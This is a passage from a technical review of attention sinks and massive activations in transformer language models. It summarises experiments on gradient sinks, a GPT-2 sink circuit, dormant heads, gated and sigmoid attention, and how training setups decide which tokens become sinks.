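In the second, third and fourth rows, the models lost most or nearly all of their massive activations but kept their sinks, and their perplexity did not get worse. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks. The last two rows show that larger activations don't bring more sinks. The 13.0% figure needs some caution, because Sun and colleagues measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to make predictions at such early positions.

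Unlike the interventions on finished models, these experiments prevent massive activations from forming during training. The model then learns another way to make a sink, whereas a finished model that already uses massive activations to make its sink loses part of it when they are removed.

### How sinks can cause massive activations

Normalisation rescales vectors to a standard size before the next block processes them, so it isn't obvious why training should produce values in the thousands. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust a model's weights. It works backwards through the network, computing gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would alter the model's error.

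If token t takes a share a(t,s) of token s's value, then the same share of t's gradient flows back to s:

gradient at v(s) = Σ a(t,s) · g(t), summed over all t ≥ s

Here g(t) is the gradient at the head's output for token t. A first token that receives half the attention of 2,000 tokens collects the equivalent of 1,000 full gradients if they all point the same way, and less if they partly cancel. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They measured it by dividing the gradient's length at the first token by the average length over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in small models they trained and in released models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

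RMSNorm limits how much of this gradient gets back into the residual stream. For a token with vector x,

gradient passed back ≤ (largest gain / rms(x)) · gradient received

where both gradients stand for their lengths and rms(x) is the root mean square of x. The reason is geometric: the same small push turns a long vector less than a short one. Making a token's vector 100 times longer lowers the limit 100-fold, while the next block still receives an input of normal size. According to Chen and colleagues, massive activations develop because they reduce the excess gradient at the sink.

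To test this, they trained models with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by |v|² / (|v|² + C), where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale greatly reduces the gradient flowing back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median gradient-sink ratio fell from 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers, but the massive activations became much smaller. A model with 1 billion parameters also had strong sinks and smaller activations.

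V-scale also shrinks the values, which might have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which the values stayed the same and only the gradients changed. Massive activations still shrank, and substantial sinks remained. This control is the best evidence that sinks can cause massive activations during training. However, the model is small, and all the models in the study are dense and similar to Llama. Gated attention may work through the same link, since *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that it weakens the gradient at the sink's value and reduces massive activations.

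The gradient account explains why a large vector is useful but not how large it will become. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) points out that the inequality gives a size sufficient to limit the gradient but doesn't limit further growth. The paper identifies weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, as the main limit on growth. Massive activations peaked earlier and at lower values when weight decay was stronger, and did not peak during the experiment when there was none. This agrees with the very large activation that Sun and colleagues found in their model without weight decay.

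McClendon and colleagues also removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient depended on the length of the whole vector, to which the largest coordinate contributed only about 5%. The sizes of the large coordinates form a continuum in the small models they trained, so this may not hold in models where two or three coordinates are much larger than the rest. Which coordinates become massive seems to depend partly on chance, since three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common. A gating channel may therefore be fixed within one trained model without having any meaning that carries over to another.

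### A different circuit in GPT-2

Unlike Llama models, GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings and a constant vector, the query bias, to every query. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows how these two additions produce a sink in the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

The first layer's feed-forward block turns the position vector of the first token into a signal with massive values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In most later layers, the key weights convert these coordinates into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. Because the bias is part of every query, every token, whatever its content, gives the first position a higher attention score.

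Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one component at a time on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half gave to the first token in layers 4 to 11:

| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
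| Swap the processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set the key weights for the three massive coordinates to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

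In GPT-2, giving the first token the wrong position vector removes its sink entirely, judged against the 0.034 of attention it would receive if attention were spread evenly. Swapping the processed signals also removes the sink, but setting the token's word embedding to zero changes almost nothing. The sink therefore depends on the token's position, not on the word. Massive activations account for only part of the sink, because 65% of the attention remains when the keys cannot use the three massive coordinates.

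None of these components is essential to sinks, since other models have sinks without a query bias, without position vectors or without feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no mechanism is universal and that removing one component will prevent sinks only in models that depend on it. The evidence supports them at the level of specific weights, but GPT-2 and Llama share a broader pattern. In both, an early block turns something distinctive about the first token into a few large coordinates, and later heads have queries that match the resulting key. The distinctive feature is the token's position vector in GPT-2 and, in Llama, the fact that the token can attend only to itself.

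## What sinks do for a model, and what changes without them

The best-supported explanation of attention sinks is that they let a head switch off. A head with nothing useful to add to a token gives its attention to the sink, whose value vector is close to zero. Other accounts describe sinks as a learned bias or as a way to limit how much information mixes between tokens, but both largely describe the same behaviour. But some sinks have large value vectors and must do something else. Models can do without most of their sinks if they have another way to switch a head off, and a large language model with such a mechanism performed slightly better than the same model without it.

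### Active and dormant heads

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, propose that many heads are active on some inputs and dormant on others. A dormant head gives most of its weight to a sink whose value vector is very small, so it barely changes the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. When they set this head's output to zero, the model's predictions got much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This test is better evidence than an attention map because it shows that the head contributes little on the texts where its attention goes to the sink.

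To see how such a head develops, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a single head on sequences drawn from a set of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one depended only on the current one, which the feed-forward block could learn alone. After three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character copied the one before the trigger, and the model needed attention to find it. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

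The model had learned both parts of the task almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps, but the sink kept growing and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Softmax moves attention to the token whose value vector does the least harm, and the more attention that token receives, the more training shrinks its value vector. For a simplified model, they proved that if the sink's value stays small and constant, the sink's score grows as half the logarithm of training time. OLMo 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a similar pattern in the layer they examined. The first token and the full stop together soon received at least 90% of the attention, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

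Barbero and colleagues describe an even simpler case in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In their example sentence, the BOS token has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe has the longest.

These examples are convincing, but researchers chose them because it is easy to tell when the heads switch on. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that other heads may switch on under less obvious conditions. The account also doesn't explain why so many heads are dormant so much of the time.

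### Sinks as key biases

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, meaning a learned constant that affects the attention weights without adding any content. This follows from the attention formula if the sink has a fixed key k* and a value of zero:

output(t) = Σ exp(s(t,i)) · v(i) / (exp(q(t) · k* / √d) + Σ exp(s(t,j)))

Here q(t) is the query of token t, and both sums run over the ordinary tokens up to t. The sink appears only in the denominator, where it reduces the weight of every other token. Its key is nearly the same in every text, so a model could store the key as a parameter instead of using a token for it.

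Gu and colleagues tested this by training models with an extra learned key in each head and its value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key. Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about massive activations. They call them implicit parameters because the activations give the sink nearly the same hidden state in every text.

The key-bias account explains why the identity of the first token matters so little, but not why a model needs such a bias. It also fails for a sink with a large value vector, which would contribute to the numerator of the attention output as well as the denominator.

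### A brake on mixing

Attention mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing makes their vectors more alike. In a deep model with a long input, the vectors could become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent this, because attention weight that goes to a sink is not available for mixing the other tokens.

They derive a limit on how strongly a small change to token i's initial vector can affect token j's vector after L layers:

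sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L · Σ a₁ · a₂ · … · a_L, summed over all paths from i to j

C is the most that any layer can amplify a change. Each a is the attention weight for one step of a path, summed over the heads, with an extra term for steps that stay at the same token. Suppose a sink takes 80% of every head's weight and the other tokens share the remaining 20% in the same proportions as before. A step between two ordinary tokens then counts for a fifth as much as it did, and a path with three such steps counts for 0.8% as much. This is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't prove that a real model mixes less.

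The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how much every token's vector changed in each layer. When they removed the BOS token, the change spread much more strongly and the attention maps became smoother.

But removing the BOS token may do more than remove a sink. In the small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the BOS token always in first position, removing it raised validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Gemma may break down in the same way, and its instability could then have causes other than the missing sink. A fairer test would apply the same word changes to two working models, one trained with sinks and one without.

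If sinks are a brake, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues tested the first prediction on Meta's Llama 3.1 family, counting the heads with a sink score above 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a first-token sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

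The last figure is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80% of the attention. It implies only that the BOS token receives at least about 63% of the attention on average (78.29% of the heads times 0.8).

To test the second prediction, they trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer texts had many more. This fits the account, but it also fits the dormant-head account, since longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens. Sinks can also form without long texts. Rizwan and colleagues trained small models on artificial sequences of 96 tokens, and the ordinary softmax version gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token.

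Preventing too much mixing can't be the only function of sinks, because Guo and colleagues' one-layer model developed a strong sink even though it had no later layers in which mixing could build up. But the mixing and dormant-head accounts are compatible, since dormant heads don't mix tokens and a model with many of them therefore mixes less.

### What massive activations contribute

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends the brake account by proposing that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

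Simple geometry suggests how the second part could work. If a sink's vector has a length of 3,000 and an attention block adds an update of length 10, the vector turns by at most 0.2 degrees. A full stop that has become a sink would therefore absorb very little from the tokens before it. Tokens that attend to the sink also receive almost no information about it, because normalisation leaves so little that is specific to it.

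In the paper's main intervention, sinks returned after the sink token's value vector was removed, even though massive activations were completely suppressed. This suggests that massive activations support sinks by keeping the sink token's content from reaching other tokens, and that they are no longer needed once that content is gone.

The paper also argues that learned biases, gates and extra normalisation can do this job instead, which would explain why the models Sun and colleagues trained with altered normalisation kept their sinks without massive activations. But each substitute the account allows makes it harder to refute. A model with strong sinks that had large, text-specific value vectors, and with no massive activations, would count against it.

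Sun and colleagues instead think massive activations affect the whole network, while sinks bias individual heads towards short-range connections.

### A task that requires a sink

These experiments show that sinks are useful, but not that softmax models need them. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that they do for one simple task. The input is a BOS token followed by tokens with random content, one of which carries a trigger mark at a random position j. The model must output the average of the tokens so far at the trigger and zero everywhere else:

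target(j) = Σ x(k) / (j − 1), summed over k from 2 to j

target(i) = 0 for every i ≠ j

The BOS token has no random content and doesn't count towards the average. The task is an idealised version of what the apostrophe head does, which is also to act only at a trigger.

The main theorem covers a single softmax attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block. For any small ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model whose worst-case error is at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, give at least 1 − ε of its attention to the sink, the BOS token, at every position except the trigger.

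The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model solves the task almost perfectly but often gives noticeable attention to ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero. The values of those tokens must then be close to zero, or they would show up in the output. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where its output must depend on the content of these tokens. Take two three-token inputs that end with the trigger and differ only in the second token, which is z in one and z′ in the other. The correct outputs differ by half of z − z′. If the values of z and z′ are both close to zero, the model's outputs can't reflect that difference, so it fails the task.

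This argument depends on the content being random. A model could also output zero by giving the first token a value that cancels the average of all the others. This works in the simplified model of Guo and colleagues, whether the sink is strong or weak, because they assume that every text contains the same number of each character. It fails when the content varies, because the average then changes from text to text and no fixed value can cancel it.

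Experiments agreed with the theorem. Ran-Milo trained one-layer models on sequences of 16 tokens and tested them on 1,000 sequences with the trigger in position 8. At all positions except the trigger's, nearly all the attention went to the BOS token. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, removed the sink without reducing accuracy. Ran-Milo also proved that a ReLU model can solve the task exactly with no attention to the BOS token.

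The result is much weaker for models with several attention layers, where it guarantees only a sink in at least one layer and at one position. In a trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention, while other heads had clear sinks.

The theorem also requires a very small worst-case error, and the proof doesn't say how small. Language models can tolerate small unwanted contributions from many heads, so the theorem doesn't show that each of their sinks is necessary. It does help predict which remedies will work. Ran-Milo's argument applies to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never increases another token's weight. Under those conditions, penalising attention to the BOS token may damage heads that respond to triggers, or create an equivalent sink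 somewhere else.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

The sinks discussed so far have value vectors close to zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these no-op sinks from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors are large enough to change the tokens that attend to them. Both kinds produce the same bright column in an attention map.

A strong sink in a head that outputs almost nothing must have a small value vector. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has length at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

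|v(sink)| ≤ (δ + ε · V) / (1 − ε)

If the sink gets 90% of the attention, the output's length is at most 0.05, and V is 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most 0.17.

To classify real sinks, Fesser and colleagues divide the length of the sink's value vector by the average length for the other tokens in the same head. They count a sink as no-op if the ratio is at most 0.2, as broadcast if it is at least 0.5, and as neither if it falls in between. In a head with a broadcast sink, the outputs should also lie along nearly one direction, because every token receives a multiple of the same vector.

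They first trained small models on artificial tasks that required one kind of sink or the other. In the no-op task, the sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than the others. Setting it to zero changed almost nothing, but replacing it with an ordinary value raised the error from 0.019 to 0.500. In the broadcast task, the model had to find one token and add a transformed copy of it to all the others. Setting the sink's value in the second layer to zero raised the error from 0.048 to 3.07. This value carried information about the sequence, since inserting the corresponding value from another sequence changed the outputs in nearly the direction that the other sequence's content required (cosine 0.94).

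The paper's results on pretrained models all come from vision transformers, which process pieces of an image and have no causal mask. In DINOv2-G, a large image model from Meta, no-op sinks were mostly in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. Zeroing a no-op sink's value had little effect on the final layer, but zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed it substantially. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. In the heads tested, broadcast sinks seem to add nearly the same vector to every image, so most of what they broadcast is not specific to the image.

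If sinks label parts of a text, they would have to be broadcast sinks, because only those can pass a label to other tokens. A sink's label could stay the same from one text to the next, as long as different parts of each text used different sinks.

Fesser and colleagues didn't test language models, where other evidence suggests that no-op sinks are more common. In Llama 3.1 8B, Guo and colleagues found that the start token's value vector was much shorter than those of other tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. Some heads could still have broadcast sinks despite this average, and finding them would require measuring the value ratio for each head separately.

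### Training without a fixed total

Removing a sink from a trained model usually harms it, as Xiao and colleagues showed in their streaming experiments. Shi and colleagues found that removing sinks completely made performance consistently worse, but moderately weakening them improved it. These results show that a trained model relies on its sinks, but a model trained without them might learn to manage in another way.

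One alternative is sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately:

a(t,i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(t,i)))

In sigmoid attention, the weights don't have to sum to one. If all 1,000 tokens in a text have a score of −12, their weights add up to only 0.006, so the head adds almost nothing to the output even without a sink. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in sigmoid models with up to 1 billion parameters. When they normalized the sigmoid weights to sum to one, sinks came back. This is strong evidence that the fixed total is a cause of sinks.

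In sigmoid attention, the weights of irrelevant tokens add up as the text gets longer. If each token has a score of −8, the weights total 0.34 for 1,000 tokens and 3.4 for 10,000. Designers can correct for this with a bias that depends on the length of the text. ReLU attention needs a similar correction, and Ran-Milo's version divides the weights by the number of tokens so far.

### Gated attention

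Gated attention keeps softmax and lets the model turn down a head's output afterwards. For token t with normalised vector h(t), the new output is

gated output(t) = output(t) ⊙ sigmoid(W · h(t))

where W is a learned matrix. If the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention went.

Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are used for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The figures for attention to the first token and for the largest activation are averages over layers. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

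| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| On each number of a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One gate for each head's output | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| On the outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
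| On the outputs, the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| On the outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The two most effective gates nearly eliminated the sink. Both have separate settings for each head, depend on the token doing the attending, and can close almost completely. The dormant-head account predicts this, since whether a head should be off depends on both the head and that token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best gate also raised the score from 52.92 to 55.27.

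Gating the values instead cut the largest activation by 88%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues say that this gate doesn't reduce the sink, although their own figures show a drop of about a third. A substantial sink remained with much smaller massive activations, which is further evidence that sinks don't depend on them. A value gate depends on the token that receives the attention, so it can make the sink's value small directly, which would make massive activations less necessary. But it can't switch a head off for one query and on for another, so the head still needs a sink for that.

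The table doesn't show that removing the sink improved the model. The gate that never falls below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged and still achieved about half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The value gate achieved more than three quarters of it. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which makes each head more expressive, and part to its filtering out of irrelevant information. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because one gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and reduced perplexity more than adding 400 million as extra experts.

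Results on long texts also give little reason to think sinks are harmful in ordinary use. After further training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the model without a gate scored 79.50 at that length on RULER, a benchmark for long contexts, and the gated model scored 79.77. The gap became large only when Qiu and colleagues stretched the models' position encoding to handle 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the model without a gate scored 31.65 and the gated model scored 58.82. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the altered position encoding, but acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation.

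Rizwan and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in models with about 1 million parameters. The gate reduced average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that average ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model, so they called the result inconclusive. Their gates had an average value of 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, close to the 0.653 average in Qiu and colleagues' experiment with the restricted gate, which also failed to remove the sink. Apparently, a model has to learn to close its gates before it can stop using a sink.

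Much larger models already use gates. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and a form of attention without softmax in the other 69. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

A gate replaces only the no-op function of a sink, because it can turn an output down but can't broadcast the same information to every token. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with and without gates and counted the sinks per image. With gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The fall in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule, because under a stricter definition the ungated model had almost none. The rise in broadcast sinks appeared under every rule they tried, although they trained only one model of each kind. If language models respond similarly,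 the few sinks that remain after gating may be the ones that carry information.

### The learned sink in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a simpler substitute, a learned number b for each head that goes into the softmax denominator:

a(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s(t,j))), summed over all j ≤ t

This is the key bias of Gu and colleagues reduced to a single number, and it acts like a sink whose value vector is zero. Because the weights on the tokens can add up to almost zero, Ran-Milo's argument no longer implies that the head must use one of them as a sink.

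A constant b may be a reasonable substitute for a real sink's score, even though that score depends on the query. When Guo and colleagues tested 128 different final tokens in OLMo 7B, the sinks' scores varied much less than those of other tokens. A head with a constant b can still become active when a relevant token scores well above b.

However, the first-token sink that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in gpt-oss still needs an explanation. The heads involved may need a sink whose score changes with the query, which b can't provide. Or the first token may broadcast something, which b can't do because it has no value vector. The length of the first token's value vector in those heads would help to decide between these explanations. A ratio below 0.2 would point to a leftover no-op sink, and one above 0.5 to a broadcast sink.

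## Which tokens become sinks, and what in training decides it

In most language models, the first token is a sink regardless of which token it is, and full stops and line breaks are the next most common sinks. Much of this depends on training. Researchers have moved the main sink to the second or third token by changing the training text. They have also nearly eliminated it by changing which predictions count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

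### The usual places

Whether a token becomes a sink depends much more on its position than on which token it is. In the vocabulary test described earlier, Sun and colleagues found that all but 113 of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 tokens develop massive activations in the first position. The exceptions were 106 of 151,936 tokens in Qwen3 8B and 2,477 of 152,064 in Qwen2.5 7B. Gu and colleagues measured attention itself, rather than massive activations, on sequences of random tokens. In Llama 3 8B, 91.23% of heads still had a first-token sink, compared with 99.02% on ordinary text. In Mistral 7B the share fell from 97.49% on ordinary text to 75.21% on random tokens, so content has some influence.

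The exceptions could matter for chat models. Most of them have embeddings that training barely changed, and a template marker that never occurred in pretraining would have such an embedding in the base model. The marker might fail to become a sink in the base model but become one after instruction tuning, because tuning gave it a usable embedding. Putting each marker at the start of the base model's input would test this.

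The most detailed counts for other tokens come from an older model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B 1,800 texts, 100 from each of 18 datasets. In every head, they flagged each token that received more than five times the average attention:

| Token | Times flagged | Share of all flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
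| Start token | 1,621,135 | 48.2% |
| Full stop | 958,992 | 28.5% |
| Line break | 636,902 | 18.9% |
| Colon | 65,078 | 1.9% |
| "Answer" | 46,297 | 1.3% |
| All others | 34,892 | 1.0% |

The percentages are shares of flagged cases and don't measure how much attention each token received. The model has 1,024 heads, which gives 1,843,200 combinations of text and head, and the start token was a sink in about 88% of them. Full stops and line breaks together account for 1,595,894 cases, almost as many as the start token. One would expect such similar counts if each text had one sink at the start and one at a delimiter, as in the base version of Llama 2 7B, where only the first full stop or line break has massive activations. If so, most of the full stops and line breaks in these texts were not sinks.

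"Answer" and the colon probably come from the prompt format, which puts a label such as "Answer:" before the reply. Such labels mark a boundary, but they make up only about 3% of the cases.

The later sinks also seem less useful than the first. Yu and colleagues moved some of the attention on them to the other tokens, one head at a time. Accuracy on MMLU improved in more than three quarters of cases, but it fell by up to 0.39% in some heads.

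There is less evidence about template markers. Two of the sinks that Wong and colleagues found in DeepSeek-14B are template tokens, but they come directly after the BOS token, so their position may be why they are sinks. Determining whether the position or the token itself is responsible would require comparing the same markers at the start and in the middle of a conversation.

### Changing the opening tokens

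To find out what determines the location, Gu and colleagues trained small models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, in chunks of 2,048. In some runs they replaced the opening tokens of every chunk with random ones, and in others they put the same fixed token at a chosen position. They then measured the share of heads with a sink, using texts of 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3:

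| Change to the training text | Sink at token 1 | Sink at token 2 | Sink at token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18% | – | – |
| Random first token | 27.03% | – | – |
| Random second token | 20.99% | – | – |
| Random first and second tokens | 1.98% | 14.08% | – |
| Fixed first token | 74.11% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fixed second token | 0.00% | 69.03% | 0.00% |
| Fixed third token | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.64% |

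A random first token makes the sink stronger, and two random tokens at the start move it to the second. Gu and colleagues take the stronger sink as further evidence that a sink token carries little meaning. But lack of meaning can't explain the move, since both random tokens are equally meaningless.

The fixed token had a much larger effect. The sink moved entirely to it at all three positions, and almost four times as many heads had a sink as in the standard model. This is probably because the fixed token has the same embedding in every text, so the model can identify it directly without having to detect that a token is isolated.

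In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) also tried placing a fixed token at later positions. It became the sink at position 2, but when they placed it at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again. So a familiar token can replace the first token as the sink only if it comes very early.

This is evidence against a chat marker deep in a conversation taking over as the main sink, but it doesn't rule out additional sinks at markers. Fu and colleagues inserted one token at a fixed position, whereas a chat template repeats its markers every turn, at varying distances.

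### BOS tokens and document boundaries

Developers usually join training documents and cut the result into chunks of equal length. A chunk can begin in the middle of a document and contain several others. With an ordinary causal mask, tokens can attend to unrelated documents earlier in the chunk. Document masking prevents this by limiting each token's attention to its own document.

Barbero and colleagues combined both kinds of mask with different uses of the BOS token, in models with about 120 million parameters that they trained on 30 billion tokens. They then measured the first-token sink with and without a BOS token at the start of the test text:

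| Mask in training | BOS token in training | Heads with a sink, BOS present | Heads with a sink, BOS absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 65.10% | 65.15% |
| Ordinary | Always first in the chunk | 90.84% | 0.05% |
| Document | None | – | 28.23% |
| Document | Before each document | 83.33% | 50.24% |
| Document | Always first in the chunk | 90.56% | 0.00% |

In the first row, the end-of-document token served as the BOS token during the test. This made no difference because the model had learned to use whatever token came first. The models trained with a BOS token always in first position relied entirely on that token. The model trained with a BOS token before each document fell in between, perhaps because some chunks began in the middle of a document, so it was also trained on other first tokens.

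Without a BOS token, Llama 3.1 8B keeps most of its first-token sink, while Mistral 7B loses nearly all of it. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's result to its sliding-window attention. But Barbero and colleagues produced the same effect in models without a sliding window by fixing the BOS token in place, so Mistral's sink may instead depend on how its developers arranged the training text.

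Without BOS tokens, document masking reduced the share from 65.15% to 28.23%. One possible reason is that masking shortens the text each token can attend to, and Barbero and colleagues found fewer sinks in models trained on shorter texts. Document masking also isolates the first token of every document, so the model gets many examples of isolated tokens in the middle of a chunk. The mask provides the boundaries between documents, but a conversation normally reaches the model as one document with no such mask, so the model would have to find the boundaries between messages itself.

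### When the first token is no longer isolated

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues limited attention to a sliding window. Tokens near the start of the text used the first token as a sink. Once the first token fell outside the window, the oldest token still visible typically did not replace it as a sink. That token had already absorbed information from the tokens before it, so it did not resemble the first token of the text. With small windows, no sinks formed.

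The first token of a new message in a conversation can also attend to everything before it, so being first in its message wouldn't be enough to make it a sink. It would need something else, such as a familiar embedding or early heads that don't attend to the previous messages.

Fu and colleagues describe Transformer-XL, an older language model whose sinks are on punctuation and other special tokens rather than on the first token of the input. They attribute this to its training, in which the model reads text in blocks and keeps information from the previous block. The first token of a block can then draw on earlier text, so nothing makes it look different from other tokens.

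Gu and colleagues also trained a model that treats the first few tokens of each text as a prefix and learns to predict only what follows. With a prefix of five tokens, exactly one token became a sink and developed massive activations. It was always in the prefix but wasn't always the first token. They attribute this to the loss, but the attention mask changed too, and either change could have moved the sink. Prefix training usually lets all prefix tokens attend to one another, so the first token no longer attends only to itself.

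### Which predictions count

Rizwan and colleagues changed the loss without changing the mask. Their models, with about 1 million parameters, read 96 tokens containing several pairs of keys and values, and then had to give the value for one key. In the standard version, the loss covered that answer and, with a lower weight, the next token at every other position. In the control version, only the answer counted. The results are averages over three training runs:

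| Predictions in the loss | Attention to the first token | Highest layer average | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position | 31.6% | 63.3% | 32.0% |
| Answer only | 4.9% | 6.7% | 33.3% |

The control model, which was trained only on answers, has an even weaker sink than Rizwan and colleagues suggest. They put an even share of attention at about 1%, but averaged over all the tokens they include, it is about 4.4%, as explained earlier. The control's share is 4.9%, so it has practically no sink. The standard model averages about seven times the even share, although its three runs varied widely (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%), while the control runs were all between 4.6% and 5.1%.

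A sink seems to require both a training objective that makes many positions produce predictions and a form of attention whose weights can't easily sum to nearly zero. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. That goes too far, because Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention to predict every token and found no sinks.

Neither version learned the retrieval task well. Choosing a value from the text at random would be right 25% of the time. The standard model also had to learn the patterns in the surrounding text, so it may have a sink because it learned to use attention for more things.

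Sun and colleagues varied the loss in much larger models, with 7 billion parameters. They counted only predictions within a certain range of positions:

| Positions in the loss | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
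| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

The upper limit hardly matters, but leaving out the early positions removes most of the sinks. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, because a head can use the first token to reduce the influence of distant text.

If early predictions create sinks, that could explain why Fu and colleagues' fixed token was no longer the sink at position 16. The first 15 tokens can't attend to it, so they need a different sink, which later tokens can also use.

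However, both studies measured attention largely at positions that had no part in the loss. Rizwan and colleagues averaged over the whole text, and Sun and colleagues tested on only 64 tokens. The models may have sinks when attending from the positions where they learned to predict. Measuring attention from the answer token in the first study and from tokens beyond position 2,048 in the second could test this.

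The table also seems to contradict Barbero and colleagues, who found almost no sinks after training on texts of 128 tokens and many more after training on longer ones. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since Barbero and colleagues trained their models on 5 billion tokens in that experiment, while Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 100 billion. Barbero and colleagues also found that sinks developed faster with longer texts, so models trained on short texts might catch up if training continued.

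### Position encoding

A position encoding tells the model where tokens are. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Gu and colleagues trained their small model with six different schemes and found a first-token sink every time:

| Position encoding | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.35% | 3.81 |
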